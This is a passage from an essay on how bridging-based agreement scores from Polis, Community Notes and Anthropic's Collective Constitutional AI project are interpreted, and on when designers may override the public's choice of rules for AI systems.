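On the second answer, a good rule is one that people accept and keep to once it is in force, so their later behaviour can show that a score was wrong. Researchers could run AI systems under high-scoring and low-scoring rules and, after six months, see which rules users on each side had complained about, tried to get around or wanted to repeal. If the high-scoring rules had fewer of these problems, the score would be evidence of quality in this sense, and the researchers could calculate how strong that evidence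 was. The projects that have used bridging scores to choose AI rules ended before this step, with a vote on the text or tests of the model.

Agreement across groups may be only loosely connected to whether a norm is good, because people's acceptance of a decision depends on how it was made as well as on its content. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people who didn't get their way to accept a decision as legitimate. According to earlier research cited in *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), this willingness depends more on whether the procedure seems fair than on the outcome.

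Their own experiment had 181 participants and covered the minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and whether employers should put domestic workers first. The researchers randomly varied whether participants talked to an AI interviewer about their experiences and whether they used an interactive display. The display placed people on a chart by their predicted support for a policy and let participants read and hear the experiences behind those views. All participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used the display considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more, but they were not consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed.

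Fulay and colleagues measured what people said during the study, not whether anyone later obeyed a rule. But if the effect lasts, the same rule could survive or fail depending on the process behind it. A score based on people's reactions to the rule's wording would not reflect that difference.

When people vote on rules for an AI, they live with the results of how the model follows them. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* cites a 2026 finding that different "executors" applying the same written constitution agreed only 73% of the time. Voters might turn against a rule they had approved because the model applies it in a way they didn't expect.

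A more basic objection is that people can live with bad rules for centuries. Schamberger discusses a reply by the philosopher Fabian Wendt, who treats wide acceptance as one moral reason in favour of a law. Other reasons can outweigh it, and it can't make an unjust law correct. But it may give a politician reason to support a law she considers second best if the public would not accept the best one. On Wendt's view, a bridging score could be evidence of one reason to favour a rule, and that reason would matter most when two rules are otherwise about equally good.

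### Rules that nobody could reasonably reject

The third answer comes from theories of public reason, which hold that a rule is legitimate only if it can be justified to everyone it governs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places this idea between consent and truth. Legitimacy depends on whether people could reasonably accept the rule, and neither their actual agreement nor the rule's moral correctness is enough to make it legitimate.

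For Rawls, reasonable people are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others will too. They also accept that careful thinkers will always disagree about religion and the good life. An employer who wants to hire only white people therefore can't veto a law against discrimination by rejecting it. Rawls applied the test to constitutional questions and basic justice, while the philosopher Gerald Gaus applied it to all the moral rules that people demand of one another.

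On this answer, agreement among reasonable people is part of what makes a rule legitimate, rather than evidence that it is legitimate. This resembles the definition reading of a bridging score, except that the agreement is hypothetical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* explains that theories based on actual consent had disappeared by Kant's time, because theorists wanted to justify uses of power that people actually opposed. Gaus asks what each person would be justified in believing after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning. Real voters may have done much less, so their votes are at best evidence of what they could reasonably accept, and voting is still an imperfect procedure in Rawls's sense.

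The standard also covers every reasonable person, whereas a score can be high when many people disagree. In Anthropic's project with the public, a statement could meet the cut-off without the agreement of 15% of each group, or about 150 of the 1,002 participants. That percentage would be the same whether one of them had a reasonable objection, in which case the rule fails the standard, or all 150 were confused or uninterested, in which case it may pass.

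Philosophers also disagree about whether people must accept a rule for reasons they share. One voter might want an impartial AI because she fears corporate propaganda, and another because his religion teaches him to hear both sides. Gaus allows people to agree for different reasons like these, while Rawls requires reasons that all reasonable people could recognise as valid, such as fairness or equal liberty. Polis votes fit Gaus's view better, since a click on "agree" doesn't reveal the voter's reason.

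Joseph Raz and other critics argue that public reason depends on an unstable idea of the reasonable person. If reasonable people are much like real ones, some will reject rules against racism or sexism, and very few rules will pass. If theorists imagine people without any prejudice or error, those people will accept whatever the theorist thinks is true, and asking what they would agree to adds nothing. Some defenders reply that moderate idealisation avoids both problems. Others accept that few rules will pass. Still others deny that public reason was meant to imitate consent, so they think it doesn't matter if many real people would disagree.

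Critics also point out that reasonable people reject the principle of public reason itself, so it seems to fail its own test. One reply is that the principle is only a condition on the use of power and forces nobody to do anything. This reply is weaker if someone uses the principle to justify resisting a law.

Even if these objections can be answered, the theory may not identify a single best rule. Gaus thought that many different rules could be justified as better than having none, and that no philosophical argument could show which is best. In his view, societies settle on particular rules through a long process in which the stable ones last because they make cooperation possible. A bridging vote might speed up the choice among acceptable rules, but some other check would be needed to show that they were acceptable.

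### What else could make both sides agree

Whichever of these answers one accepts, it makes sense to consider other explanations before treating a high score as a sign of quality. One is that the statement is a platitude. Hardly anyone wants an AI to be partial, so agreement that it should be impartial doesn't help decide between proposals that people would actually make. It would be more useful to ask whether an impartial AI should give equal space to a view that most scientists reject, and the groups may well split on that question.

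Public reason has a similar difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on it, everyone may share an abstract ideal that supports no definite conclusion, but they may no longer all share it once it is detailed enough to support one.

Low stakes can also produce agreement. A voter gives up nothing by clicking "agree" under "the AI should protect my privacy", but she may object when the AI can't remember her medication from one day to the next. Her vote records her sincere opinion of the statement but poorly predicts whether she will keep supporting the rule. Designers can get better evidence by describing the trade-off in the question or letting people try the rule before they vote.

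Sometimes the burden of a rule falls on people who have no vote on it. Adults in both parties might support a rule that an AI must tell parents what their teenage children have asked it, but a survey of adults would not include the teenagers. Many of the people of Japanese descent removed from the West Coast in 1942 could not vote either, because the law barred immigrants from Japan from becoming citizens.

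The people a rule harms can also be outvoted inside the groups, because bridging protects a minority only if the software puts its members in a group of their own. Suppose a proposed rule says that an AI should never discuss strong painkillers. In each of two large groups, 4% of people live with severe pain and all of them reject the rule, while 90% of the others agree with it. Agreement in each group is 0.96 × 0.90, or 86.4%, which gives a GAC of about 0.75, above the 0.723 cut-off for Anthropic's list. Yet the patients' objection looks reasonable, so on the third answer it could be enough to defeat the rule. On the first answer, the other voters' approval is weak evidence because most of them have had little reason to think about the subject.

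### Does vague wording win votes?

People who approve of a vague rule may disagree about what it means. One voter may think that an impartial AI gives both sides equal time, while another thinks it follows the evidence wherever it leads. Both can agree to the rule now and argue about it later. Dong, Thorburn, Konya and Bakker expected vague statements to bridge better and tested this in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (October 2026).

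Their measure of ambiguity needs many people to apply each statement to particular cases, so they used language models to score hundreds of statements. GPT-5 received pairs of statements and wrote cases that would, if possible, comply with one and violate the other. It also invented a varied set of raters, typically 30, with opposed roles and interests. Another model played each rater in turn and answered two questions about each case: whether a statement permitted it, and whether the statement prohibited it. Both questions were needed because a rule may do neither. For example, "Students cannot use AI for their homework" doesn't settle whether a student may use AI to quiz herself.

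The four Polis datasets came from the Taiwanese consultation on Uber and from Austrian consultations on energy, housing, and production and consumption. The researchers compared each statement's ambiguity with its max-min agreement across the two opinion groups. They excluded statements that fewer than 20% of either group had responded to, leaving 63 to 133 statements per dataset. They also repeated the analysis with other thresholds.

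Changing the threshold didn't produce a stable positive link in any dataset. In the energy consultation, more ambiguous statements did slightly worse, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.30 at thresholds from 10% to 40%. The researchers suggest that both groups may endorse a statement only if it offers something concrete, and that vague statements may reassure neither side about what would happen in practice.

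However, the measure behind these results is uncertain. The researchers compared simulated raters with real ones on only 20 policies about speech at universities. For each policy, 30 Americans, split evenly between Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged 20 real controversies. The simulated and human ambiguity scores had a rank correlation of 0.48. No human raters checked the scores for the Polis statements, which the models read in machine translation from Chinese and German.

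Noise of this kind can hide a real effect. If the 0.48 also applied to the Polis statements and the errors were random, a true correlation of 0.30 between ambiguity and bridging would appear as only about 0.14. With 63 to 133 statements, chance alone can move a correlation by 0.17 to 0.25 in either direction. The four datasets together make a strong positive effect unlikely, but they could have missed a modest one. The study is also correlational and doesn't adjust for differences such as statement length.

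Even if the true correlation is zero, the winning statements would be about as ambiguous as the others, so designers would still need to test them on cases before putting them into an AI's constitution.

### Views that only a minority holds

Bridging-based ranking scores each statement separately. A view that 20% of each group holds gets a max-min score of 0.20 and stays off the list, however long the list is. Other methods evaluate the list as a whole. In February 2026, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet compared several of these methods in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, using Americans' answers to six questions about protest and the right to assemble.

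One method counted approvals, and another ranked opinions by max-min agreement, meaning the level of agreement in the political group that agreed least. A third looked for opinions that together covered the widest range of views. The rest came from the theory of elections and aimed at proportional representation. The basic version, justified representation, applies when n people vote and the list has k places. In any group of at least n/k people who all approve of some opinion in common, at least one person must approve of something on the list. With 100 voters and five places, the rule applies to such groups of 20 or more.

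That guarantee is weak. Suppose three voters are choosing a list of three opinions. Two of them approve of A and B, and the third approves of C and D. The list A, C, D satisfies the rule, even though the third voter gets two of the three places. Stricter versions therefore match each selected opinion to about the same number of voters. Hafid and colleagues added a stricter version that also tries to avoid near-duplicates.

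A person counted as unrepresented if they approved of nothing on the list. On the two more controversial questions, lists based on the number of approvals left about as many people unrepresented as random lists did, or more. Bridging consistently left fewer people unrepresented than counting approvals did, but usually more than the proportional methods, especially on short lists. It also covered the range of opinion better than counting approvals when the list was short. The new method left the fewest people unrepresented on lists of two or three opinions, and its short lists were less repetitive than those of the approval-based methods. Bridging found the opinions with the highest agreement across groups, as it was designed to do.

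The comparison between bridging and the other methods is based on little data. The two controversial questions had 105 and 307 participants, and software predicted many of their votes. The researchers repeated the study on British groups of five, where every vote was real, but had to leave out bridging because the public data didn't include political leanings.

Being "represented" also means little if the list includes a platitude. Anyone who approves of "protests should be peaceful" counts as represented, even if the list leaves out everything else they care about. The stricter methods reduce this problem by matching only a limited share of voters to any one opinion.

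For a report on what the public thinks, these results favour a proportional list, or at least a second list beside the bridging one. An AI constitution is different because a model can't follow every group's favourite rule if the rules conflict. A view's place on a proportional list shows that enough people hold it, but not that it is correct or that anyone may impose it on the rest.

Minority views can still affect the quality of the rules that win. The few Americans who objected in 1942 were right, and a list that included their views would have shown everyone else their reasons. On the third answer, too, a minority that could never get its own rule adopted may have a good enough objection to block somebody else's. An agreement rate of 86% shows that some people didn't agree, but not whether the patients among them have a reasonable objection. That depends on what they would say about living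 without advice on painkillers.

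## What may designers override under each reading?

A vote will eventually select a rule that the people running it think is bad, or leave out one they think is good. Whether they may override the result depends on what they take the score to mean. If agreement is evidence of quality, better evidence can outweigh it. If the score is a measurement, they can correct measurement errors. If it defines the consensus, they can only correct breaches of the voting procedure.

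### Six interventions

| Intervention | Quality reading | Measurement reading | Definition reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting some voters | Yes, if their votes say little about quality | Only votes that don't express a real person's view | Only votes that broke the rules |
| Correcting the sample or groups | Yes, if agreement then becomes better evidence | Yes, to match the population more closely | Only if they differ from what the rules specified |
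| Merging or rewording statements | Yes, if the new text is better | Yes, if voters would accept the new text | Only if the rules provided for it |
| Rejecting a winner as false or harmful | Yes, with evidence more reliable than the vote | No | No |
| Adopting a loser as right | Yes, with evidence more reliable than the vote | No | No |
| Replacing voters with a model's predictions | Yes, if the model judges quality better than voters do | Yes, if it predicts their votes accurately | Only if the rules counted predictions as votes |

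"No" here means that designers are not allowed to change the result. They can still decide not to act on it, just as a government can ignore an opinion poll without saying the poll was wrong.

The party supporters rejected nearly every note about the failed dam, accurate or not. On the quality reading, designers may ignore their votes on this subject because the votes carry no information about the dam. On the measurement reading, the supporters' distrust is part of what designers set out to measure, so designers have to count those votes, but they should still remove fake ones. For example, if 700 of 1,000 accounts agree with a statement but one person runs 200 of the 700, then 501 of 801 people agree, which is 63% instead of 70%. On the definition reading, designers may remove the extra accounts only if the rules allowed each person one vote.

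In the April 2026 interview published by archive.tw, Jay Baxter said that Community Notes may treat raters with very similar histories as one person. This limits manipulation, but some of those raters may be different people who think alike. On the quality reading, merging them loses little, because a second rater who always votes like the first adds little evidence. On the consensus reading, both would have to be counted, as they would in a poll.

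Pollsters correct their samples to match the population. Suppose 60% of respondents are under 40, compared with 40% of the population, and that 90% of the younger people and 60% of the older ones agree with a statement. The raw agreement rate is 78%, and weighting the ages correctly lowers it to 72%. On the quality reading, designers would instead choose groups that are biased in opposite directions. For a note about vaccines, they might divide raters by trust in health agencies rather than by left and right. On the definition reading, designers may reweight the sample or change the groups after the vote only to restore the sample or groups that the rules called for.

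The readings also differ on rewording. On the quality reading, an editor may correct the date in a popular note because the correction improves it. On the measurement reading, the edit is acceptable if voters would accept the new wording, and the best way to find out is to ask them. On the definition reading, the reworded statement is a new one that hasn't won, unless the rules authorized editors to reword winners.

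If designers can prove that a winning note gives the wrong year for the flood photo, they have a reason to reject it only if agreement is treated as evidence of quality. If agreement is the definition of consensus, the note still qualifies despite the error, because the raters did accept it.

To adopt an item that lost the vote, designers need positive evidence that it is right, and showing that the voters were badly informed isn't enough. But most accurate notes on X fail, so failure there is weak evidence against a note and is easily outweighed. The county's records would have been more than enough to justify publishing one of the 51 notes that debunked the rumour about missing votes in Los Angeles. On the measurement reading, designers could promote such a note only if a fuller count found more agreement, and on the definition reading only if someone had miscounted.

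Whether a model can replace voters depends on the reading. Under the quality reading, it has to tell good items from bad ones more reliably than the voters do. Under the measurement reading, it has to reproduce their votes, including their mistakes, so a model that rejected every false statement would be a poor substitute for people who accept some of them. Under the definition reading, neither kind of accuracy matters if the rules called for votes by people.

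### A rule with 95% agreement

Suppose 95% of each of two opinion groups in a norm-setting project agree with this rule: "If a child swallows a cleaning product, the AI should tell the parent to make the child vomit." Its GAC is about 0.90, well above the 0.723 cut-off in Anthropic's project. The designers believe the rule is harmful because a corrosive product can burn the child's throat again on the way up.

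On the quality reading, designers have to compare their evidence with the vote. Suppose that before the vote they thought a first-aid rule for poisoning was equally likely to be good or bad, and that they think broad agreement across opposed groups is ten times as likely for a good rule as for a bad one. The vote then raises the probability that the rule is good to 91%. They then consult poison specialists who, judging by their record, reject 99% of bad first-aid rules and 1% of good ones. If the specialists reject this rule, the probability falls to about 9%, and the designers may override the vote.

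A hunch would not be enough for the designers to claim that they know better than the voters. If they have misgivings about 60% of bad rules and 30% of good ones, those misgivings lower the probability that the rule is good only from 91% to 83%. They might still refuse to take a 17% risk with children's lives.

The answer also depends on how much evidence the vote provides. If the designers assume that ordinary people know nothing about poisons, the agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the same hunch lowers the probability from 50% to 33%. Designers could justify almost any override by rating the voters' knowledge low enough, so they need evidence for that rating too. They could, for example, test the participants on first-aid questions with known answers.

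On the measurement reading, the 95% result is valid whatever the specialists say. The designers may explain the medical advice to the participants and ask them again. If agreement falls to 20%, informed people reject the rule, and the designers should publish both figures. If it stays at 95%, they must report that the public supports the rule, even if they refuse to train a model on it.

Under the definition reading, designers can look for fake accounts, miscounted votes or people placed in the wrong group. If they find nothing that changes the result, that result is the consensus. They may give doctors a role in the next vote, but they can't apply that change to this one.

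The quality reading gives a clear answer here because specialists' advice on poisons has a record that others can check. Suppose the rule instead required an AI to tell parents whenever their teenage children asked it about sex. Research could show whether this stops teenagers from seeking help. But if the designers object that the rule wrongs teenagers even when it does them no measurable harm, no panel has a proven record on that. Which evidence is better depends on what makes a norm good, and designers who can't say what that is have no basis for claiming that theirs is better.

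### Why Community Notes has no override button

X discounts raters who often disagree with the provisional verdicts, which makes most sense if agreement across opposed groups is evidence of quality. On that reading, X could also justify removing a note that experts had shown to be false, but the designers of Community Notes have refused to give themselves that power.

In 2021, during the Birdwatch pilot, Twitter began working with the Associated Press and Reuters to have professionals check the accuracy of notes. A spokesperson told Poynter, a journalism institute, that the agencies' feedback would help the team assess notes but would have no direct impact on which ones Birdwatch elevated. Twitter's *Building a better Birdwatch* (2022) describes their role as helping staff "assess the quality of information elevated by Birdwatch participants". The Community Notes guide later reported that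 professional reviewers had rated most notes highly on accuracy, and that it was rare to find one they agreed was inaccurate. The guide doesn't give a percentage, and its wording leaves out notes on which the reviewers disagreed.

The agencies mainly supported Twitter's Curation team, which worked separately from the notes and added context from reliable sources to large or controversial conversations. The partnership was meant to let the team add more context, faster. Twitter could therefore publish what professionals had found without changing the result of a vote on notes.

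When Baxter and colleagues discussed the design in 2024, the designer Lucas Neumann said the company had no button to promote or demote a note and had never changed the status of one. Keith Coleman said the team would treat a bad note as a fault in the system, and would rather take down all of Community Notes and improve it than take down one note. In the 2026 interview, he recalled that when he told the company's trust and safety staff about this plan, they asked whether he was serious and what would happen if there was a bad note.

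Coleman's main argument is about trust. He asked why anyone would trust a note that was only the tech company's opinion. The argument is compatible with the quality reading, because the team wants notes to inform people, and a correct note does little to inform readers who think the company planted it.

Pressure from powerful people is another reason not to let staff override individual notes. In an interview with Coleman, Audrey Tang imagined a head of state phoning Elon Musk to have a note removed, and Coleman said such requests do come in. The company can answer that it has no override button. Staff who could delete a false note could also delete a true one to please a president. Giving up the power to correct individual notes might therefore make notes more accurate overall, even if the staff sometimes know better than the raters.

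Coleman also said that the decision "needs to be the people's opinion" and called having no override "fair and clean and principled". These remarks are closer to the definition reading, because a fair procedure can be worth respecting even when it gives a worse answer.

The policy leaves some errors in place. Baxter said that incorrect notes are rare and that they disappear because they attract raters who mark them unhelpful. That works if enough raters on at least one side recognize the mistake. It wouldn't have helped with an error that both sides shared, such as the belief that acid caused ulcers.

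X has also kept control of the rules that produce the verdicts. Twitter's *Challenges*, a page in the Birdwatch guide, says that raters with a record of "high-quality contributions" get more influence, and that the team has procedures for detecting when quality falls below set thresholds. Wojcik and colleagues tried several families of algorithms and chose the one that did best at informing people and appealing broadly. X invites outsiders to propose other scoring methods, but it develops its code internally and publishes it with each update.

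Changing these rules can reverse many verdicts at once. In the earlier example with ten raters, a note that nine friends and one opponent approved had an intercept of 0.36. Lowering the cut-off from 0.40 to 0.35 would publish it, along with every other note whose intercept falls between the two cut-offs. This is harder to abuse than overriding single notes, because the change affects both sides' notes and outsiders can rerun the code. But rerunning the code wouldn't show whether someone had chosen the new cut-off with a particular note in mind.

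Meta makes a similar promise that the community decides what gets written and rated. Its Oversight Board, however, recommends overriding the whole system in some places. The Board argues that community notes rest on an assumption that "consensus signals can reliably approximate accuracy", and advises Meta to leave out countries with a history of coordinated disinformation networks. It also advises against introducing notes before major elections if political institutions are at serious risk and Meta's safeguards are too weak. This argument treats agreement as evidence of quality, because the Board would rather withhold the programme than allow misleading verdicts where agreement no longer tracks accuracy.

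### What Anthropic's project changed

The measurement reading fits Collective Constitutional AI best, so the main test of its designers' choices is whether the finished constitution still reflects what participants accepted. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their choices introduced "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning decisions other researchers could reasonably have made differently.

They began by writing 21 seed statements, because participants in pilots without seeds had been confused and had proposed statements outside the project's scope. The seeds included opposing views, such as putting the common good above individual preferences and the reverse. Seven came from ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. Huang and colleagues thought the seeds were unlikely to have materially affected the result, since the project ended with 275 statements and only the first few voters were more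 likely to see the seeds.

That may underestimate their influence. At least eight of the 21 seeds reappear in the finished constitution or among the statements the researchers merged, including four of the seven based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants voted on the seeds like any other statement, so the measured agreement is real. The researchers also found that about half the concepts in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, but part of that overlap may come from ideas Anthropic's team supplied.

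Moderators then removed about three-quarters of participants' statements, using criteria set in advance. Removing duplicates and nonsense is acceptable on any reading. Removing "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to do so is harder to defend. The model's inability is a good reason not to train it on the statement, but people can want something that isn't yet possible. Because moderators removed the statement before anyone could vote on it, the results don't show how many people wanted it. Removing offensive statements has the same drawback if the aim is to measure opinion, although the researchers had an obvious reason not to show them to participants.

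Merging the winning statements could have changed what people agreed to. The researchers combined three statements into "The AI should be kind, honest, objective and helpful." One of the originals covered only kindness. If 85% of a group agreed with each of three statements, as few as 55% might agree with all three, because the 15% who didn't agree could be different people each time. If that happened in both groups, the GAC would be only 0.30. The real overlap was probably much larger, but nobody measured it.

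Merging the statements had a sound reason, since an idea that many people submitted in slightly different words would otherwise have gained extra weight in training. Three people merged the statements independently and then settled their differences by consensus. This guards against one person's quirks but not a bias all three share.

The rewording caused a clearer change. A participant wrote "Never sexually harass", which a moderator expanded to "The AI should never sexually harass users." In the constitution, this ban on conduct became an instruction to compare responses and choose the one users would be least likely to see as sexual harassment. Anthropic's training method needed comparisons, so some such change was unavoidable, but someone who voted for the ban might not consider the new version equivalent.

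The researchers chose the cut-off of 95 ideas for a practical reason, to match Anthropic's constitution. On the measurement reading, this is acceptable as long as they describe the list as the most widely accepted ideas, not as everything the public accepts. On the definition reading, they would have needed to fix the number before anyone voted. On the quality reading, they would have needed evidence that ideas above the line made better principles. As an alternative to a cut-off, they mention keeping every statement and giving those with higher scores more weight in training.

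None of these choices involved rejecting a popular statement because the researchers thought the public was mistaken. The weakest point is that Huang and colleagues report no vote on the finished text. A vote like those Konya's team held would have tested the merging and rewording together, though it couldn't have recovered statements the moderators had removed.

### Can designers overrule anyone they disagree with?

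The quality reading seems to give designers a veto. People usually think their own opinions are better supported than opposing ones, so designers could take any unwelcome result as proof that the voters were wrong. Asking the public would then be pointless, since designers would accept its answer only when they already agreed with it.

Defenders of the quality reading can reply that designers' disagreement with a vote isn't evidence that the vote is wrong. To override it, designers have to cite a source that is independent of their own preferences and has a better record than the voters on this kind of question. The poison specialists meet both conditions, but the designers' misgivings meet neither, and the same is true of a language model they trained to share their views.

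Even a good source can produce a biased result if designers consult it selectively. Suppose 200 rules win. The designers like 100 of them and dislike the other 100, and each group contains 10 bad rules. The designers send only the rules they dislike to a panel that catches 90% of bad rules but wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. The panel removes 9 bad rules and 9 good ones. Of the 11 bad rules that remain, 10 are ones the designers liked. The panel judged every rule it saw honestly, but the designers' preferences still shaped the list. To prevent this, they would have to name the source before the vote and have it review all the winners, or a random sample of them.

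The definition reading leaves designers no say once the votes are in, but it does not avoid the problem, because they have already chosen the groups, the wording and the score. In the earlier example from Polis, statement D beat statement C when there were two groups, and C won after the group that liked D less was split in half. Instead of vetoing D, a designer who preferred C could choose a clustering method likely to produce three groups, then say that the public had picked C.

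Moats and Ganguly argue that no way of consulting the public is completely neutral. They cite British public hearings on nuclear power in the 1970s, which required certain kinds of evidence and sidelined the views of activists who wanted to argue about cost instead of safety. The rules left little room for the economic argument, so officials didn't have to reject it.

Someone who accepts the definition reading can answer that designers should publish the rules in advance and let others challenge them. That would help, but under this reading a challenger has to argue that the rules are unfair. They can't object that a grouping misrepresents how people divide, as they could under the measurement reading, or that it makes agreement worse evidence, as they could under the quality reading. If the designers reply that the public should decide what is fair, they need another vote, and that vote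 needs its own rules.

### Who decided?

Designers who override a result on grounds of quality can no longer claim that the public decided. If they reject the rule about vomiting because the specialists opposed it, the specialists and the designers made that decision, though it may be the right one.

An override also affects what designers can say about the rest of the list. Suppose they remove 5 of 95 popular ideas. They can still truthfully report that the public supports each of the other 90. But if they were free to remove any idea they considered bad, the 90 are the ones that both the public and the designers accepted. The designers could accurately say that they chose these rules after asking the public, but not that the public wrote them.

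Participants in Anthropic's project might have expected more influence than they had. They read in the instructions that the researchers would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior" and that voters would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab. Huang and colleagues write that they took seriously the responsibility of invoking "democratic legitimacy or public will", and that they tried to avoid strong claims about representing the will of the American public. Designers who plan to reserve a veto should say so in the instructions, since some people may not want to vote if others can set the result aside.

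Coleman's team made the opposite choice. They can say that raters decide which notes appear, but only because they leave up notes that their own reviewers consider wrong. The claim is weaker than it used to be because X's own AI accounts now write more than half of the helpful notes, which means the raters choose largely from what X has written.

### Safety and law

Some overrides don't depend on what the score means. Suppose a note reveals a private person's home address. Even if the note is accurate, raters on both sides find it helpful, and it passes under the published rules, X could remove it because it endangers someone. X wouldn't have to claim that the score was wrong on any of the three readings.

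Coleman, one of the makers of Community Notes, said that the company would act on a single note only if it broke the platform's rules. X states on its help page that its teams can't edit or modify notes, but it also lets anyone report a note for breaking those rules. Legal duties work similarly, since a court can order a company to take down a defamatory statement without knowing how many people agreed with it.

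Designers can tell such an override from a quality override by asking whether they would still object if the statement were true and the voters had understood it perfectly. They would still object to publishing the address. An objection that a note gives the wrong year for a flood would disappear, so it is about quality, even if the designers call the note "harmful misinformation".

Rules for an AI are harder to sort, because bad rules are often dangerous ones. In the worked case, the designers could cite a safety policy that bars any instruction likely to cause serious injury, and refuse to train a model on the rule about vomiting. They would still need medical evidence that the policy applied, but they wouldn't have to deny that 95% of each group supported the rule or that it won fairly. They would also have to apply the policy to rules they liked, and they should publish it before the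 vote. If they wrote it only after seeing the result, participants would have good reason to suspect that the designers were using safety as an excuse to reject a rule they disagreed with.
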